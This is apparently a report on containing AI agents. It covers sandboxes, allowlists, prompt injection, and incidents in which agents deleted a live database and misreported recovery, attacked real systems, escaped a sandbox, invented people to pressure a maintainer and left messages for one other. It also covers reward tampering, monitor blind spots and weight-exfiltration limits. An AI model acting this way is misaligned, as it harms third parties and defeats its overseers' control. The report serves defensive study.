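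The virtual machine caused practical problems. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside it, so Cowork was unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the harness outside and left only code execution inside, which it says had little effect on security. Companies' security software also can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine, so administrators can only retrieve records of it afterwards.

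In all three products, the widely used isolation tools worked, and the failures occurred in parts Anthropic built itself, such as the proxy that enforced Cowork's allowlist. This supports another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that protection mechanisms should be small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. They reasoned that ordinary use would not reveal errors in these mechanisms, because ordinary users don't try to access what they shouldn't.

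### How OpenAI's Codex compares

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes similar controls for Codex, its coding agent. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can do, and the approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. Lecture slides from UT Austin explain both Codex and Claude Code with the questions "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?"

OpenAI's Codex has three common sandbox modes. In read-only mode, it can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit the project and run routine commands there. The third mode, "danger-full-access", removes the file and network limits.

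The two products differ most in their defaults. On a developer's computer, Codex normally starts with its sandbox on and network access off. Claude Code's sandbox stays off until someone turns it on, so a new user depends mainly on permission rules and on review by a person or a second model. Codex's sandbox enforces limits from the start, but tasks that need the network require an approval or a change of settings.

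Codex also has an optional automated reviewer, which examines only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as leaving the sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action does not run, in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to deny access by default.

When Codex runs in the cloud, OpenAI separates setup from the agent's work. During setup, the system can use the network and any secret keys to install the software the project needs. It then removes the keys before the agent starts and, unless the customer chooses otherwise, disconnects the network. The agent therefore can't leak the keys, but it also can't use them to install a private software package that it later finds it needs.

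When its own employees use Codex, OpenAI (2026) adds rules that they can't override. Codex has to stay in one of the two restricted sandbox modes, although certain harmless commands may run outside the sandbox without approval. It can contact expected websites freely, needs approval for unfamiliar ones and can't reach a site where anyone can post text publicly. Its web searches use copies of pages that OpenAI has stored, so it is less likely to encounter instructions that an attacker has just placed on a live page.

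## What harm can a restricted agent still do?

Suppose the agent looking for the shop's postage error wrecks the customer records instead. Perhaps it had permission to change them, or reached them through an approved website that can do more than the developer realised. The developer may have thought the sandbox was on when it was off, or the agent may have broken out of it. The damage is the same in every case, but each needs a different fix. For example, a stronger virtual machine would not help if the agent had permission to change the records.

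### Harm within the granted access

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to stop making changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than a thousand companies, and then wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep customers' development databases separate from their live ones.

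Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's input, and nothing in the harness enforced it. Separate databases apply least privilege, because an agent that can reach only a test copy can't damage the live data. That doesn't help when the agent's job is to change live data. An agent that corrects a shop's customer addresses needs write access to the real records, and that access also lets it delete addresses. Backups are more useful here than finer permissions. If the shop copies its database every hour to a place the agent can't reach, it loses at most an hour of orders to the agent's mistakes.

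An attacker can cause similar damage on purpose through prompt injection. Suppose an agent that answers the shop's email can also issue refunds, and a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to refund every order from last month. If the agent obeys, the harness receives an ordinary refund request from an agent with permission to make one. The attack may also leave little evidence because, as Anthropic points out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Inspecting the agent's tools in advance doesn't solve this, because a company can check the program that fetches documents from a website but not every document a stranger might put there.

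Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeed about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5 to 6% of the time with 100 adaptive attempts, based on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Repetition alone could explain the whole increase. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, at least one of 100 would succeed 9.5% of the time. A true rate of 0.06%, which also rounds to 0.1%, would give 5.8%. An attacker who doesn't care which agents are compromised can also target many at once. If 10,000 customers' agents read the same poisoned web page, a 0.1% success rate means about ten successes.

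Injected instructions can also outlast the session in which they arrive. If they get into an agent's memory or a notes file, the agent reads them again every time it starts.

Models do much worse when the harmful instructions come through the user. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic sent a colleague some routine-looking instructions to run in Claude Code, one of which would send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic's model-level defences are designed to detect departures from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instructions. Anthropic says a human contractor would have done the same, and concludes that only limits on files and network traffic could have prevented the theft.

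Criminals also use prompt injection. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a January 2026 attack on Cline, a coding assistant whose makers used an agent to sort reports from users. Anyone could submit a report, and the attacker submitted one containing instructions for the agent. As a result, thousands of computers ran another agent, OpenClaw, with full access and without their owners' consent.

An agent can also misuse its access with no attacker involved. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could break into simulated networks. It ran the agents in virtual machines, but gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an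 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

No agent broke out of its virtual machine or tried to. The agents did all of this through a connection that AISI had chosen to provide. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model (21%), and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, out of 35 (3%). These rates are hard to generalise from because the runs affected one another. One agent left messages and accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

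The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs agents had the instructions they needed and still went outside the test. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for those models, and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough. A permission can become too broad without anyone changing it, because a more capable model can do more with the same connection. AISI now wants its staff to justify internet access for each test, and is building finer network controls.

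### More functions than the designers had in mind

A finer control would be an allowlist of sites that hold the tools an agent needs. In AISI's test, GitHub would probably have been on the list, because programmers publish a lot of software there. But the agent also proposed its malicious code on GitHub, and agents left messages for one another there, so a designer who allowed the whole site for downloads would have allowed both of these too.

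Willison (2026) gives a harmless example. He asked Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's cloud, to test a new kind of virtual machine, but the agent's environment couldn't run one. The agent could save code to GitHub, though, and GitHub will run tests on code saved there. So the agent used GitHub's computers to run the experiment, then deleted the file that had started it. Willison called this a creative solution. The agent's permission to store code also let it run code on computers that could do something its own environment could not.

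Anthropic learned about this problem when an outsider reported an attack on Cowork. Cowork must contact Anthropic's servers to work, so their address was on its allowlist. Hidden instructions in a document led Claude to send a user's files to that address, where they ended up in an attacker's account. The proxy had checked the destination and correctly found it on the list. After the attack, Anthropic began to describe each allowlist entry as a "capability grant". This one allowed uploads to any Anthropic account, including a stranger's.

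Anthropic fixed this by checking whose account a request uses as well as where it is going. A new proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine passes only requests that carry that session's own credential. The proxy has to be there because Anthropic's servers can't tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. A proxy that checks only destinations can leave traffic encrypted, but one that checks accounts or functions has to read each request and interpret it correctly. That takes more custom software, and the custom parts of Anthropic's products were the ones that failed.

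A permission can be too broad even when it covers a single function. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a case involving a gym where an agent's permissions determined which part of a booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could act on. CoSAI wants each permission to specify the person the agent is acting for, the action, the thing it affects and the conditions. For example, "cancel reservations" might become "cancel the logged-in member's reservations up to an hour before the class". An agent that passes part of its job to another agent should also pass on less authority than it has.

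Writing these narrower permissions takes work, and somebody has to predict what the agent will need. If the gym forgets that parents book classes for their children, the agent will refuse a reasonable request. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred this kind of error because it gets noticed, in this case when the parent complains.

### A boundary in the wrong place

After OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own in July 2026, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs in which it could have reached the internet. All six were hacking exercises with fictional targets, in environments that an outside partner, Irregular, had built. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation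 with no internet access. Anthropic and Irregular also believed that it had no access, but a misunderstanding between them had left the connection open.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. The rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can reach them is probably higher, since the boundary was presumably closed in many of those runs, as intended. The victims didn't provide a reliable warning, as the two organisations that Anthropic was able to contact hadn't noticed anything.

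Anthropic at first judged the incidents to be closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the model's alignment. Its prompts had told Claude that its surroundings were simulated, and in a hacking exercise the assignment is to attack the target. The newest of the three models involved had also stopped on its own once it realised its target was real, which gave Anthropic some "cautious optimism".

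Anthropic revised this explanation in September. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of an internet connection. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

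Anthropic now thinks the models had considerable evidence that they were on the real internet and tended to interpret it in ways that justified carrying on, which it calls biased reasoning. It also describes the models as reckless, meaning that they kept trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic regrets relying on what Claude wrote to make strong claims in July about what Claude believed.

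To test the new explanation, researchers restarted models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Anthropic is most concerned about the incident with Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When the researchers made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, which saw each piece of evidence without the rest of the run, were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system.

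Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer rules might have helped. The model that had stopped by itself in the original run continued the attack in most of the reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck.

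If a model is told "You do not have internet access" but someone has misconfigured the network, the statement is false, and the model has a reason to doubt that anything it finds online is real. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies when the network is open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is closed, and to confirm that the task has a solution. Testers should also have the model look for a way out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and without an internet connection. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

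Configuration mistakes may be more common than broken sandboxes. When Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests that used its own sandbox tools, it found several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to harm outside the sandbox. It found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems.

A boundary can also take effect too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user confirmed they trusted it. Anthropic fixed them by delaying such code until the user accepts.

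### A broken boundary

In the July incident that prompted Anthropic's review, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have had much worse ones.

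OpenAI says the model that primarily drove the incident was an internal research prototype it did not intend to release. Limits on a company's products alone would therefore not have covered it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) cites difficult tasks without a "safe exit" as part of the explanation. AISI and Anthropic drew a similar lesson from agents whose tasks had no permitted solution. An agent has less reason to look for a way round the rules if a test lets it report that it is stuck and accepts that as a result.

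EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes changes OpenAI had announced by 18 November. The company restricted internet access and began monitoring its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involved tools. It also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to the article, the incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

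The problem continued after July. Green (2026) reports in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after an agent reached an outside service.

Standard virtual machines may also be weaker than their users assume. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) cites a test by the security company Trail of Bits in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped often enough to remove the tester's doubts. Each feature of a virtual machine, even a display, adds software in which a capable agent may find a flaw. Anthropic wrote in May that the standard isolation tools in its products were dependable, but those products mostly ran agents trying to do their users' work. Such agents are much easier to contain than a model that specialises in hacking and is looking for a way out. By the end of August, Anthropic had moved its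 own high-risk hacking tests to stronger isolation.

### Is sandboxing enough?

Some security engineers think OpenAI's incident revealed more about OpenAI's sandbox than about AI. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a classic failure of isolation. OpenAI had separated its agents from one another but left a component they could all reach. Web browser designers, by contrast, assume an attacker will eventually get through the sandbox, so they add further barriers to limit the damage. Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, believes that even an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped from such a sandbox with the right harness. He thinks people were surprised only because they had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better.

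These critics want stricter isolation, and Johann Rehberger, who studies prompt injection, came to a similar view after testing a different safeguard, Claude Code's auto mode. In August 2026, he reported an attack that got past it about 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Rehberger advises people to run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict the agents' network traffic and keep passwords where the agents can't reach them. Willison agrees that a sandbox is the only safe choice if an attacker might target the agent.

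Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, argues that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly prosaic. A better sandbox doesn't change a model's willingness to attack it, so engineers have to find every serious flaw before the model does, which becomes harder as models improve.

Green describes a danger that remains even if no agent escapes its sandbox. Agents in separate sandboxes at OpenAI discovered that they could leave instructions for one another in a service they shared, and the instructions changed what the recipients did. Email, Slack and shared documents connect people's personal agents in much the same way. A message that can take over the agent reading it and make that agent pass it on can spread as a worm, without further help from its author. OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on such messages, although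 Green knew of no case outside the laboratory. Lemmer-Webber (2026) had given a similar warning in March in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, after the attack on Cline reached about 4,000 computers.

Whether a message spreads in this way depends on how many agents read what a compromised agent writes, and on how often the message takes over a reader. If each compromised agent has 50 readers and the message takes over 4% of them, each compromises two more, and the tenth round alone adds 1,024 agents. If the message takes over only 1%, each agent compromises half an agent on average, and the outbreak ends after about two agents in total. At the 0.1% that Anthropic reports for a single attempt, each agent would need more than 1,000 readers to keep the message spreading. At 5%, which attackers reached after 100 adaptive attempts, slightly more than 20 would be enough.

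Operators can therefore slow a worm without strengthening any single sandbox, either by training models to resist injected instructions or by reducing the number of agents that read one another's output. A shared software library, for instance, could let agents download files but not add any. The two oracles that each supplied half of an answer raised a similar problem, because each kept to its limit but nobody had checked what they could do together.

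Anthropic and OpenAI now favour several overlapping defences, including better-aligned models. Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident to test whether newer models behaved better. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. At those rates, if a mistake leaves the sandbox open in one run in 1,000, about eight runs in 10,000 would be severely harmful with Mythos 5 and about three with either newer model. The real benefit could be larger or smaller, because models may behave differently outside a simulation.

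Another layer that catches nine out of ten of those actions would reduce the three to 0.3, but only if the reasons for the model's behaviour don't also affect what the layer misses. They may well do so. Anthropic found that a monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to conclude that the environment was simulated. Auto mode, whose reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main incidents.

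Training may explain some of the models' tendency to cross boundaries. Anthropic experimentally trained a model on 80 tasks from its real training runs that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, the resulting model was inclined to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models misbehaved less. This suggests that removing faulty tasks from training could make agents less likely to test their restrictions, but the work is hard to finish. When Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems.

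Anthropic aims for Claude to behave appropriately even when the other layers fail. But better alignment would not help much in a case like February's credential theft, where the user had unknowingly requested the theft.

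## Where do agent systems still limit what may be said?

An agent that both reads the shop's email and issues refunds is open to prompt injection. The shop can reduce the risk by giving the two jobs to separate models and limiting what the reading model may pass on. The reading model then has a restricted output channel inside an agent system, but its answers go to another model instead of a person.

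### Between models

Simon Willison described the basic arrangement in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, which uses two large language models (LLMs). A *privileged* model can use tools but never sees text from outside the system. A *quarantined* model reads that text but has no tools. An ordinary program stores each of the quarantined model's answers in a variable. The privileged model can refer to the variable by name and decide where its contents go without seeing them.

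Say a user wants to send a colleague a summary of the day's email. The privileged model has the program fetch the emails into one envelope, has the quarantined model put a summary into another, and sends the summary to the colleague. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tool for forwarding anything, so the most it can do is write a bad summary.

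In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into a system called CaMeL. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's privileged model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a program called an interpreter carries it out. The interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from and applies security rules before every tool call. If a poisoned document supplies a new address for the summary, the interpreter can trace the address to the document rather than the user and block the email.

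In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured a large loss in task performance with CaMeL, although *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its performance as comparable to that of other agents. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat tasks with attacks hidden in the data. The undefended agent completed 61.9% of the tasks, and 41.5% of the attacks succeeded. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 30.9% of the tasks. Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL three attempts at a plan instead of ten to save computing, but that explains only a little of the loss, since CaMeL's creators had reported a completion rate of about 35%.

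A plan written in advance can't easily adapt to what the outside text contains. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, call a task *data dependent* if the right actions depend on what the tools return. Adding a meeting to the calendar only if someone has emailed to ask for one is data dependent, whereas summarising email takes the same steps whatever the emails contain. By their count, 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks are data dependent, compared with more than 40% of its banking and chat tasks.

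For such tasks, the privileged model has to learn something about the text. Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, let it learn a *typed value*, such as yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list. Their system, FIDES, can handle the meeting request in five steps:

1. The privileged model calls the tool that fetches the emails, and the program hides them in a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether any email requests a meeting, and specifies that the answer must be yes or no.
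3. It opens that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, it asks the quarantined model to put the date, time and participants into another variable, which stays closed.
5. It calls the calendar tool and passes it the closed variable.

The software that runs the quarantined model lets it generate only output of the permitted type. If that type is a yes-or-no answer, an attacker whose email took complete control of the model could still send only "yes" or "no", neither of which is an instruction. As with a low-bandwidth oracle, designers can consider every possible answer in advance.

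A wrong value can do harm even when its format is restricted. Suppose the shop's quarantined model may return only an order number, whether the customer wants a refund, and one of five reasons. It can't pass on a hidden instruction to refund every order from last month, but a stranger can still cause a false "yes" for one order, and the privileged model will treat it like any other "yes". The shop would need a separate check that the order belongs to the sender. In the calendar example, an attacker can also choose the words in the closed variable, which the user will later read as a calendar entry.

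#### What information-flow control costs

FIDES labels every piece of data to record whether it came from a trusted source and who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result keeps all the restrictions of its sources. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both. Before each tool call, a program checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might allow a bank transfer only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. Another label records the data's type, so the company can make an exception for a decision based on a single yes or no.

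Costa and colleagues tested this approach on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Design | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without rules, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, but with rules, none succeeded against either. The rules therefore provided the security, and FIDES recovered some of the usefulness they had taken away. If the four groups of tasks count equally, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without the rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the variables better, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with it. Costa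 and colleagues left typed answers out of these runs because most AgentDojo tasks don't need them, so the results don't show how well typed answers work.

#### Testing typed values

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) tested typed values, with quarantined models that could return only numbers, true or false, and choices from a list. For a shopping agent, the quarantined model gave each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for its relevance and one for how strongly it supported the product. For a calendar agent, it turned the other person's emails into a list of time slots. For a bug-fixing agent, it turned a bug report into a category of bug and numbers identifying the files and lines that might be at fault.

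| Agent | Tasks solved without defence | Tasks solved with defence | Successful attacks without defence | Successful attacks with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence caused no measurable loss of performance when the agent needed only a few numbers. Bug reports explain problems in words, and without that explanation the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues also needed considerable trial and error to design the format for bug reports.

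The zeros cover only injected instructions, because Jacob and colleagues do not count misleading information as an attack. The shopping agent resists some misleading information by using the median review score. If five reviews score 7, 8, 8, 9 and 9, the median stays at 8 even if an attacker changes a 9 to a 0. Someone who posts dozens of fake reviews can still move the median, as they could mislead a human shopper.

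Types also differ in how much information they can carry. A score from 0 to 10 has 11 possible values, whereas an integer of unlimited length could encode a paragraph. Jacob and colleagues argue that a number can't contain a command, and they keep lists short so that an attacker can't spell out a message in them. Limiting the size of each number would also be sensible.

False values are a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents. The privileged model writes a plan with branches for whatever might appear, and the quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a login page is open. These plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo. Injected text can't add an action to the plan, but a deceptive web page can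 cause a false answer and send the agent down a branch that suits the attacker. Some attacks still worked when other models checked the answers.

The design also made the agents much less capable. Of 109 tasks that an undefended agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

Private data can leak even when the plan runs as written. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of these designs, describes an attack in which the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the plan was going to send anyway. Tagging the notes as private lets a program block the reply. But a plan can also reveal information through its choices. If an agent accepts an invitation only when a private diary shows a free evening, the sender learns from the word "accepted" that the evening is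 free, even though the word doesn't come from the diary. CaMeL's strict mode tags such choices too. Costa and colleagues chose not to block this kind of leak in FIDES because doing so would forbid too many useful actions.

#### Limiting length instead of type

Hu and colleagues' own design, Twin Agent, allows only a little free text. An "Explore Agent" reads the untrusted material, follows the work of a "Safe Agent" that holds the tools, and sends it short hints about what to do next. In the bug-fixing tests, hints were limited to 100 characters, and a filter blocked suspicious ones. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of 232 bugs, and no standard attack succeeded. The undefended agent fixed 61.2%, and 97.0% of attacks on it succeeded. Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run.

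A hundred characters make 800 bits, which allows far too many possible hints for anyone to check them all. Hu and colleagues rely instead on their observation that successful attacks on the latest models tend to be long. In effect, they are estimating K, Armstrong and O'Rourke's smallest harmful message, when the reader is a model. K is easier to estimate for models than for people because researchers can attack a model as often as they like.

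The estimate depends on how strong the tested attacks were. Attacks designed specifically against Twin Agent caused the malicious action in 11 of 232 runs (4.7%). None of those 11 attacks worked again in five reruns each, so luck played a large part, but an attacker can keep trying. Longer hints let the agent fix more bugs but also let more attacks through.

Anthropic warns that developers could undermine designs of this kind by trusting a sub-agent's output more than raw web text because it comes from their own system. If injected text survives in that output, it then carries more authority than it did on the original page.

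### At the edge of a data centre

Companies also limit how much data can leave the computers that hold a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

Model weights are large files, which makes them harder to steal. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the systems where the weights are stored. A thief must then either copy the weights slowly or cause unusual traffic that security systems can block. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would have great difficulty finishing before anyone noticed.

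Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or a million megabytes. At one megabyte a second, copying them takes a million seconds, about 12 days. At one gigabyte a day, it takes 1,000 days.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a cap is a hard limit. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that by any method. The paper credits the idea to earlier work, including a 2024 report on securing weights by Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND.

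The cap has to leave room for customers, though. A service that sends out 10 gigabytes of ordinary answers a day could in principle carry the terabyte in 100 days. Customers would complain if every answer turned into nonsense, so a thief would have to hide the weights in a small part of the traffic. If the thief used 1% of it, the theft would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes verifying answers because they could hide the weights. It also recommends quotas, fixed formats and a rule that every message leaving the server must match an incoming request.

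Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, which could cut the time needed to steal them from months to days. At one gigabyte a day, the 1,000 days would become 10 to 63. The lower compression figure has better support, since they demonstrated it on a small model. A company that bases its cap on the uncompressed size of the weights may have much less time than it thinks.

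*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. It also suggests that a company could send out less data by keeping systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the protected area, removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or sending only combined results.

Rinberg and colleagues propose a much tighter limit for the most capable models. The strong model would send out only yes/no answers, and a weaker model outside would use them to write the full reply. The strong model would then be a low-bandwidth oracle whose only user is another model. If a million customers a day each needed ten answers, it would send out 1.25 megabytes a day, and sending out a terabyte would take about 2,200 years.

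In one test using two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted a problem, asked the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 ten yes/no questions about its attempt, and then revised it. Haiku corrected between 7% and 72% of the problems that it had got wrong and Opus could solve, depending on the subject. The 72% figure comes from only 12 problems.

Opus contributed less than these figures suggest. On school-level maths problems, Haiku corrected 23% with Opus's help and 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the benefit came from rechecking its work. Opus also had the correct solutions in these tests, which it would not have in normal use. However, Haiku often failed to ask about its real mistake, and on programming problems it did clearly better when Opus wrote the questions as well as answering them.

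A bandwidth cap protects the weights but doesn't prevent harmful answers. A cap of one gigabyte a day allows 8 billion bits. Since every extra bit doubles the number of possible messages, the cap would have to be hundreds of millions of times lower for people to check them all.

### At the point of delivery

The code, files and reports that an agent produces in a sandbox are an output channel even if the agent has no network connection, because people use them outside the sandbox. This channel is usually wide. For example, a 50-line program with 40 characters per line holds 16,000 bits.

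Jacob and colleagues showed that an attacker can get a file through this channel. Their undefended bug-fixing agents worked on copies of real software in isolated containers. Each bug report contained an attacker's instruction to create an unrelated file, and in 98.9% of the runs that file ended up in the finished *patch*, the set of changes that the agent hands over. The containers didn't have to fail, because delivering a patch was the agent's job. The file was harmless, but a malicious one could have reached everyone who installed the software.

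Once a developer runs the code outside the sandbox, it has the developer's access to files, passwords and networks. Sometimes code runs without the developer starting it, as with the Claude Code flaws that let a downloaded project run code before the user trusted the project.

Testing catches many ordinary mistakes, but most tests check only whether software does what it should, not whether it does anything else. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the undefended agent fixed 61.2% of the bugs, and 97.0% of the attacks succeeded. If both figures describe the same runs, at least 58% of the patches fixed the bug and also carried out the attacker's instruction. A team can learn more by running the new code in another sandbox, with invented customer records and no real passwords, and watching which files and websites it tries to reach. This still won't reveal harmful code that runs only on a particular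 date or after a particular input.

A person who reads the patch would probably notice a change to an unrelated file. A harmful line in a file that the agent had to change anyway is much harder to spot, especially in a long patch. If fixing the postage error should require changing only one file, a program can do the simplest part of the review by rejecting any patch that changes any other, much as a fixed format restricts an oracle. But the team often doesn't know in advance which files a repair will need.

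The protected version of Jacob and colleagues' agent wrote its patch on a clean copy of the software, using only the typed description of the bug. This kept the attacker's instructions out of the patch. The design would not help if the model writing the patch made a mistake or had aims of its own, because that model would still choose every line. Designers can check all of a low-bandwidth oracle's possible answers in advance, but nobody can do this for patches. A software team therefore has to examine each patch, knowing that a hostile agent would have written it to pass review.

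Reports can be harder to check than code because they can't be run. A manager who reads an agent's analysis of a sales trial sees the conclusion but may not see which customers the agent left out or why. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that such choices can steer even trained practitioners. The manager can ask for the data and code along with the report, so someone else can repeat the analysis. Ideally, that person starts before reading the agent's version, since they may make different choices and reach a different conclusion.

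## How do the two approaches compare on the same task?

Suppose a company with 400 employees learns that its payroll program underpays anyone whose shift runs past midnight. The fault is in one of the program's 16 files. The company could ask an oracle for a hint, give an agent unrestricted access to the live payroll, or choose something in between.

### Four ways to repair a payroll program

In the most restricted set-up, an oracle reads a copy of the program and names one of 16 files, so each answer carries 4 bits. A programmer opens the file, finds the fault and repairs it.

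If one of 16 files contains the fault and each takes an hour to check, a programmer without an oracle would need about 8.5 hours on average to find it. A correct answer from the oracle cuts this to one hour. If the oracle names a wrong file, the programmer spends an hour on it and then an average of eight more searching the other 15, for a total of nine. Even a hostile oracle therefore wastes only half an hour on average, provided the programmer can recognise the fault. A programmer who trusts the oracle too much might do more harm by changing a file that had no fault.

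The company could instead ask the oracle to write the repair. A repair of twenty 40-character lines comes to 6,400 bits. The oracle still can't touch the payroll, but once the programmer installs the code it wrote, that code can read salaries and bank details and send payments. A hostile oracle could include a line that changes where the wages go on some later date, and the programmer would have to spot it by reading the code.

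A sandboxed agent gets a copy of the 16 files and records for some invented employees, but no network connection. It can run the program, see the wrong pay for a night shift, change the code and try again, so it is likely to catch many of its own mistakes. The programmer then reviews a patch, as with the oracle's repair, and has the same difficulty spotting a deliberate trap. The sandbox has to withstand more than the oracle's box, because the agent can run programs inside it.

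Finally, the company could give an agent network access and live credentials. In one afternoon, the agent could read the employees' complaints, correct the program and pay them what the company owes. It could also pay the wrong people, or follow instructions hidden in a complaint to change the sender's salary.

| Set-up | What crosses the boundary | What the system can reach | Who must check | Worst plausible result |
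|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle names a file | 4 bits | Nothing directly | The programmer who opens the file | Lost time, or a change to a sound file |
| Oracle writes a repair | About 6,400 bits of code | Nothing directly, but the installed code reaches the live payroll | The programmer who reads the code | Hidden code diverts wages |
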